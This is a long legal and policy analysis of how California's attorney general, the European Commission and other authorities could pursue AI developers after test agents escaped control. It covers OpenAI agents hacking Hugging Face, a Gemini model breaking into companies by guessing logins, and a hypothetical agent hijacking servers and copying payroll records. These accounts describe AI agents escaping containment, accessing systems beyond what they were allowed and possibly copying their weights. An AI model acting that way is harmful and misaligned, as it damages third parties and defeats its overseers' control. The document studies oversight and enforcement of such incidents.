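Bonta seeks penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, rather than under SB 53. This is probably because SB 53 does not fit the incident well. State officials had already said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and a spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Under the older law, the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, while SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

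The maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation:

| One violation for each | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agent in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Californian who read a misleading statement (hypothetical) | 1 million | $5 billion |

A court would be unlikely to award anything close to the last figure, because the judge also weighs how serious the conduct was and what the defendant can afford. But penalties can still be large when each misleading statement counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI's public assurances may therefore lead to far larger penalties than the attack itself.

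The complaint also asks the court to end a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. If the state wins, the court could order OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors its agents, which would come closer to a rule about control than anything in SB 53. OpenAI could object that the attack harmed one company, not the public. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. The state answers that a future loss of control could endanger any product that relies on a computer or an internet connection (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The court would then have to decide whether such a risk is already a nuisance.

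When OpenAI learned of the attack may also matter. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But OpenAI's technical report says the company made the link first and then told Hugging Face. Both could be true if Hugging Face's public announcement prompted OpenAI's search. Internal messages should show what happened.

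The state has had trouble getting such evidence. Johnson reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In the EU, an incomplete answer to a formal request can lead directly to a fine. California has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but a lawsuit gives it more ways to demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

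Bonta has some leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over other developers, because OpenAI began as a charity. It needed his office's agreement when it restructured in 2025, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the state secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

Other states may follow. Iowa's attorney general leads a coalition that has told OpenAI to preserve its records on unreleased models, safety policies and testing. Forkast lists 15 other members, including Texas and Florida, and interprets the letter as preparation for a lawsuit. If OpenAI destroyed documents after such a warning, a court could penalise it for that alone. The agents escaped from an internal test, but the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency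 From OpenAI* describes the incident as the release of an experimental model. OpenAI could easily challenge a lawsuit that relied on this description.

### Whether regulators have enough people

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of whom work in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs of the Code of Practice had called for the unit to have 100 staff.

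If a full investigation of one developer takes ten specialists a year, cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would occupy half the unit. The other 20 people would have to read the safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports of every other provider of a model with systemic risk, and answer the companies' lawyers. Like the outside investigators at OpenAI, the Commission would probably have to use AI agents to read the transcripts, preferably agents that run on a model from a company it is not investigating.

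The Commission can also appoint outside experts, from the Scientific Panel or through an open call. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it casts doubt on the independence of the people with the most relevant experience. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce all have current agreements with OpenAI. The regulation does not ban such experts, so the Commission could still appoint one for a case against a different developer and explain why. The provider could submit objections.

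State governments, by contrast, are short of engineers. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, and they can handle a case about misleading statements much as they would in any other industry. To ask a court for an order on sandboxes and monitoring, they will also need engineers to say what the order should require and to check a year later whether OpenAI has complied.

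## Enforcing the duties across borders

If a court orders OpenAI to change how it contains its agents, California can send an engineer to the company's offices to check, but the European Commission cannot do this on its own authority. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, whose models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, are all American companies. Google disclosed its case on 18 September. Soares reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies after finding information online and guessing login details.

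### How the AI Act binds a provider abroad

The AI Act's model rules apply once a company places a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained. A provider from outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate. Article 54 requires the representative to check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and give the AI Office information on request. The Office may write to the representative instead of the provider.

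The representative gives the Commission a contact in Europe but not much more. It knows mostly what the provider tells it, and the Act's fines for general-purpose models apply only to providers. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. That would give the Office a useful warning but also leave it without its contact.

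A company that never offers a model in the EU does not need a representative for it.

### A failure in an American laboratory

Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and damages only a company in Texas. The damage is not in itself a breach of Article 55, because the article concerns risks with a significant impact on the EU market. But if the model comes from the same pre-training run as one on sale in Europe, the escape is evidence of how well the provider manages a risk that Europeans face too. Article 55 also doesn't limit the reporting duty to incidents in the EU.

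If the model has no such link to the EU market, the Commission's case is much weaker. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains how the Act's definitions of a model, a provider and market placement together exclude such a model. It suggests that lawmakers may eventually create a category of "quasi-provider", with duties during training and testing.

The Commission might instead rely on the rule that the Act covers foreign systems if people use their output in the EU. An escaped agent's commands could run on a server in Paris. But the recital that explains this rule refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, and nobody at the developer intended the attack.

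Competition law offers a better precedent. In a 2017 judgment about the chipmaker Intel, the Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. An attack on a French hospital might pass that test, but the Texas incident would not. The court has not applied this reasoning to the AI Act, whose scope depends on other conditions. Still, the reasoning may help explain why the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the summer's breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Even that question can be hard to answer, because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris.

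### Evidence, staff and fines

Officials may not search an office or compel a witness in another country without that country's consent. The Commission therefore depends on the provider to hand over evidence, and can fine it for refusing. This works reasonably well for documents and remote access to a model, but less well for witness testimony, since an engineer who has left the company and lives in Seattle can ignore the Commission's requests.

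A US statute lets a foreign tribunal, or a party with an interest in its proceedings, ask a federal court to order someone to produce documents or testify. In a 2004 dispute between Intel and AMD, the Supreme Court held that the European Commission's competition proceedings qualified. An investigation under the AI Act resembles those proceedings, but US judges have discretion to refuse such requests.

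A case in one jurisdiction can also produce evidence for use in another. California's complaint against OpenAI refers to more than 50 losses of control that the company had not made public. The Commission can ask the company for details, and an incomplete answer could lead to a fine.

Collecting a fine is easy if the provider has money in Europe. The EU treaties make Commission fines enforceable through the courts of the member states, which could seize the provider's bank account or payments its customers owe. Collecting is much harder if the provider has nothing there. California's law on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties, and American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penal laws.

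France's data protection authority fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and another €5.2 million in 2023 for not showing that it had complied with the first decision. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million and said it would examine whether the directors were personally liable. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Commission could more easily enforce its decisions against OpenAI and Anthropic, because they have subsidiaries and many paying customers in Europe. It would have the most trouble with a small foreign developer that gives its model away.

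### Withheld models and copied weights

A provider can avoid the model rules by keeping a model out of the EU. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its multimodal Llama models there, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2 withheld rights to those models from people and companies based in the EU, but allowed Europeans to use finished products that contained them. A foreign company that sells such a product in the EU would count as the model's provider, although it may know little about how Meta trained the model.

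Withholding a model from the EU protects Europeans from some risks, such as a faulty agent in a hospital, but not from an attack over the internet. The threat of losing EU sales also has less effect on a developer that was not planning to sell the model there.

Open-weight models are hard to withdraw because copies may exist in many countries. If the Commission ordered a developer in Shenzhen to withdraw a model, the developer could delete its download page, but people who had already downloaded the model could upload it again elsewhere. The order would mainly stop official updates and warn European companies. Regulators can more easily enforce the rules against companies that use the model, since a deployer in Rotterdam must meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems wherever the weights came from.

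### State and federal law in the United States

The American laws that apply to laboratories come from the states, and the federal government is trying to replace them. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the order as a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially displacing state AI laws. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the Commerce Department had until 11 March to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force. The order named only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

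An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override ("preempt") a state law, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Developers therefore still have to comply with California's SB 53. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same.

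#### The lawsuits

The first lawsuit challenged a Colorado law that covered uses such as hiring and mortgage lending. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case that month. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

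On 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* explains that the two sides, including Colorado's attorney general, had jointly asked to suspend the case because legislators might change the law. The judge did not rule that the law was unconstitutional. In May legislators replaced the law with a narrower one based on giving people notice. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says this may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

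So the federal government got much of what it wanted without a court judgment. The lawsuit may not have been the main reason, since Colorado had already postponed the law once and its governor had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules.

xAI has so far failed to block Minnesota's ban on software that generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported the company's challenge, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 September the court denied the company's request to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The court did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, and the company has appealed.

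Neither case has much bearing on duties of control. The equal protection argument does not obviously apply to SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex. A free speech argument might apply, because SB 53 forces companies to publish documents. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. California could reply that facts about safety tests are more like a product warning than an opinion about speech.

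The White House also argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That is a reason for Congress to act, but it is a weaker argument in court, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

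The same White House framework would let states keep general fraud and consumer protection laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such a law, so it might survive even if Congress displaced SB 53. OpenAI could argue, however, that an order on how it must contain its test agents would in effect regulate AI development.

#### The bills in Congress

Three proposals from 2026 would combine federal duties with limits on state law:

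| Proposal | Duties for developers | Effect on state laws | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Requirements for frontier models, among many other subjects | Displaces laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, in tiers by developer size | One national standard for transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House, 23 July |
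| Senate draft | A duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks; the government could block a model's release | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The think tank LawAI called the draft the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, then introduced the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, welcomed the Act's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

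Two days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, OpenAI revealed that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin called this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Whether the bill would have required a report depends on how it defines an incident. If Congress copied California's definition and displaced the state laws, no state could fix the gap that let the attack go unreported.

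The Senate draft would go furthest on control by letting the federal government block a model's release. This would bring US law closer to the Commission's power to keep a model off the market, although companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The power to block releases would do little about an agent that escapes months before release.

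*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by mid-September the window for passing a law before the November elections was "essentially shut". Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that new rules would still have to survive a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber to override, and sees this as an opening for lighter rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe.

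SB 53 already allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

### American pressure on the EU

The US government has used trade talks to press the EU on its digital rules. In a joint statement in August 2025, the two sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecom companies. That December, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country over what it called censorship of Americans. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner responsible for digital policy.

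None of this changed the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The EU did postpone the high-risk duties in July 2026, officially because standards and national authorities were not ready. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had also asked for a pause. American pressure may have made the decision easier, though the public record does not show that it did. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule, and the Commission sent its first requests to developers the same month.

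The pressure could still affect enforcement in ways that are hard to document. If the Commission chooses a smaller fine or waits until January to open a case, outsiders will not know whether it did so because of tariffs or because of the evidence.

### Which tools for cooperation bind anyone

Regulators could overcome some of these obstacles by sharing what they know. Most of the tools for doing so are voluntary:

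| Tool | Whom it binds | Use after a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Article 78(5) of the AI Act | Nobody has to share | Exchange of confidential evidence |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody | Comparable incident reports |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it, once it is in force | A basis for national laws and exchange of information |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nobody | Shared test methods |
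| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Nobody | General evidence and discussion |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | Its member states, in criminal cases | Rapid preservation of data abroad |

Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision because the AI Office will hold information that matters for American public safety and cybersecurity. Finding the right counterpart is difficult, however, because the United States has no federal regulator for frontier models. SB 53 lets California's emergency office pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but it does not mention foreign authorities. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but it is a research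 body and Article 78(5) refers to regulators.

Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of developers' internal-use assessments. A finding about dangerous internal models is "considerably less useful" if it stays in one state agency, since national security is mostly a federal matter. But companies may be less candid if they expect several governments to read their assessments, so wider sharing would need firm confidentiality rules.

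The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its reporting framework in 2025, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for a complete report. A common form helps only if countries agree on which events to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions. The OECD's definition of an incident includes breaches of intellectual property rights and any harm to property, whereas the EU's "serious incident" covers harm to property only if it is serious. An AI agent's copying of a company's private code might therefore meet the OECD's definition but not the EU's. Both definitions require actual harm, while California's can cover deception before any harm occurs.

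Sidhu and colleagues argue that countries must eventually reconcile such definitions because legal duties depend on them. They also ask when a repeated or widespread failure counts as one incident. If 700 agents attack one company and three countries each file a report, a shared database might list one incident, three or 700. Such data would make it difficult to tell whether loss of control was becoming more common.

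The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council members, to enter into force, and binds only states that ratify it. It requires states to provide for oversight of AI systems and to manage their risks to human rights, but lets each state decide how to apply these requirements to private companies. Research on unreleased systems is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception suits the case of an escaped test agent better than the AI Act's exception does, although an attack on a software company might not interfere with any of the three.

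Ten governments, including the EU, the United States and Britain, founded the network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Its members run joint tests and compare methods, which could eventually help an official in Brussels rely on a test from London. The network has no power over developers. Since 2025 the UN has also planned a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel can assess evidence about loss of control but cannot investigate a company or order it to do anything.

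The most useful binding treaty is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which is much older than these bodies and does not mention AI. France, the United States and Canada all belong to it. One member can ask another to preserve computer data at short notice, for at least 60 days, while it prepares a formal request for access.

### One escape, three countries

Suppose that in March 2027 a California developer is testing an unreleased model. An agent running on the model escapes, takes over rented servers in Canada and uses them to copy the payroll records of 20,000 people from a company in Lyon. Nobody is injured. The model comes from the same pre-training run as one on sale in Europe.

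| Who | What they can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Information, access to the model and better containment, from the developer | The developer will probably invoke the research exemption |
| France's data protection authority | Notice of the breach within 72 hours, from the Lyon company | It is less clear whether data protection law covers the developer |
| French prosecutors | Preservation of the server data, through Canada | Hacking law punishes people who act deliberately |
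| Canadian police and courts | Records and copies of the servers, from the hosting company | They need grounds under Canadian law or a request from France |
| California's attorney general | Documents and testimony, from the developer | The developer must have broken a law that he enforces |
| California's emergency office | An incident report within 15 days, from the developer | Without an injury, the case must involve deception and greater catastrophic risk |
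| The Lyon company | Compensation, from the developer | It must win in court and then collect |

To stop the agent faster than any of these demands would, the Lyon company should first call the hosting company in Canada, whose terms of service almost certainly forbid hacking. It should ask the host to copy the servers before shutting them down, because the copies may be the only evidence that the agent has not been able to alter. Meanwhile, the developer can cut off the agent's access to the model, unless the agent has copied the weights.

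Criminal law is a poor fit for such cases. Huxiu observes that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a series of crimes. But French prosecutors would need to show that somebody at the developer knowingly let the attack happen, and carelessness in testing would not be enough. American courts can order the developer to produce records it controls, even if the servers are in Canada, so a prosecutor in California would face fewer obstacles than one in Lyon.

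The Lyon company can sue in France, where the damage occurred, and French law would normally apply. If it wins €2 million in compensation, a California court may enforce the judgment after checking that the French court had a fair basis for hearing the case. The exclusion for fines does not apply to compensation, so the company might collect its €2 million in California even though the Commission could not collect a €600 million fine there.

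The demands depend on different facts. If the model had no link to one on sale in Europe, the AI Office would lose its best argument, but the demands from the prosecutors and the Lyon company would be unaffected because they depend on where the damage occurred. If the victim were in Texas, the French demands would disappear and the AI Office's would remain, at least in principle.

### Whether strict or loose rules spread

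The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide to keep selling in Europe. The effect is strongest when a company cannot cheaply make a separate product for the EU. Training a frontier model is very expensive, which favours a single version for all markets, but a developer can easily choose a different release date for each market.

For example, take a developer that earns a yearly profit of €12 billion, of which €1.5 billion comes from the EU. If the EU requires risk tests that cost €100 million a year, the developer will run them to keep its European customers. The results apply to the same model everywhere, so the rest of the world benefits too. Now suppose the EU requires the developer to hold each new model back for two months and the delay wipes out its profit for that time. The cost would be

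- €12 billion / 6 = €2 billion if it delayed the release worldwide;
- €1.5 billion / 6 = €250 million if it delayed the release only in the EU.

The developer would delay only in the EU. Controlling access to a large market therefore works well for spreading tests and documents to other countries, but much less well for spreading delays or bans.

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI uses one framework for both California's law and the EU's Code, and most of the leading American developers have signed the Code. Governments also copy one another. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, and South Korea uses the same compute threshold. But CSIS finds that countries and US states still disagree on key definitions and scope, and that such details have often delayed legislation.

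Colorado narrowed its law, New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties. These changes give some support to the opposite view, that governments will loosen their rules to attract AI companies, but New York was matching a neighbouring regime and the EU lacked standards. Illinois tightened its rules by requiring audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that Wiener predicted audits could return in California under its next governor.

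Relocating also gains a developer little if the law applies to its products wherever it is based. A company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still meet California's definition of a frontier developer, and the EU's rules depend on where it sells. Location matters much more for testing. A company could run its most dangerous experiments in a country with no rules on internal use and bring only the finished model to Europe. Competition between governments to loosen rules is therefore most likely to affect testing inside laboratories, where the failures of 2026 began. The EU has little power to prevent this unless the Court of Justice reads the research exemption narrowly. For now, the strongest limits on American laboratories are state laws, which Congress may replace.
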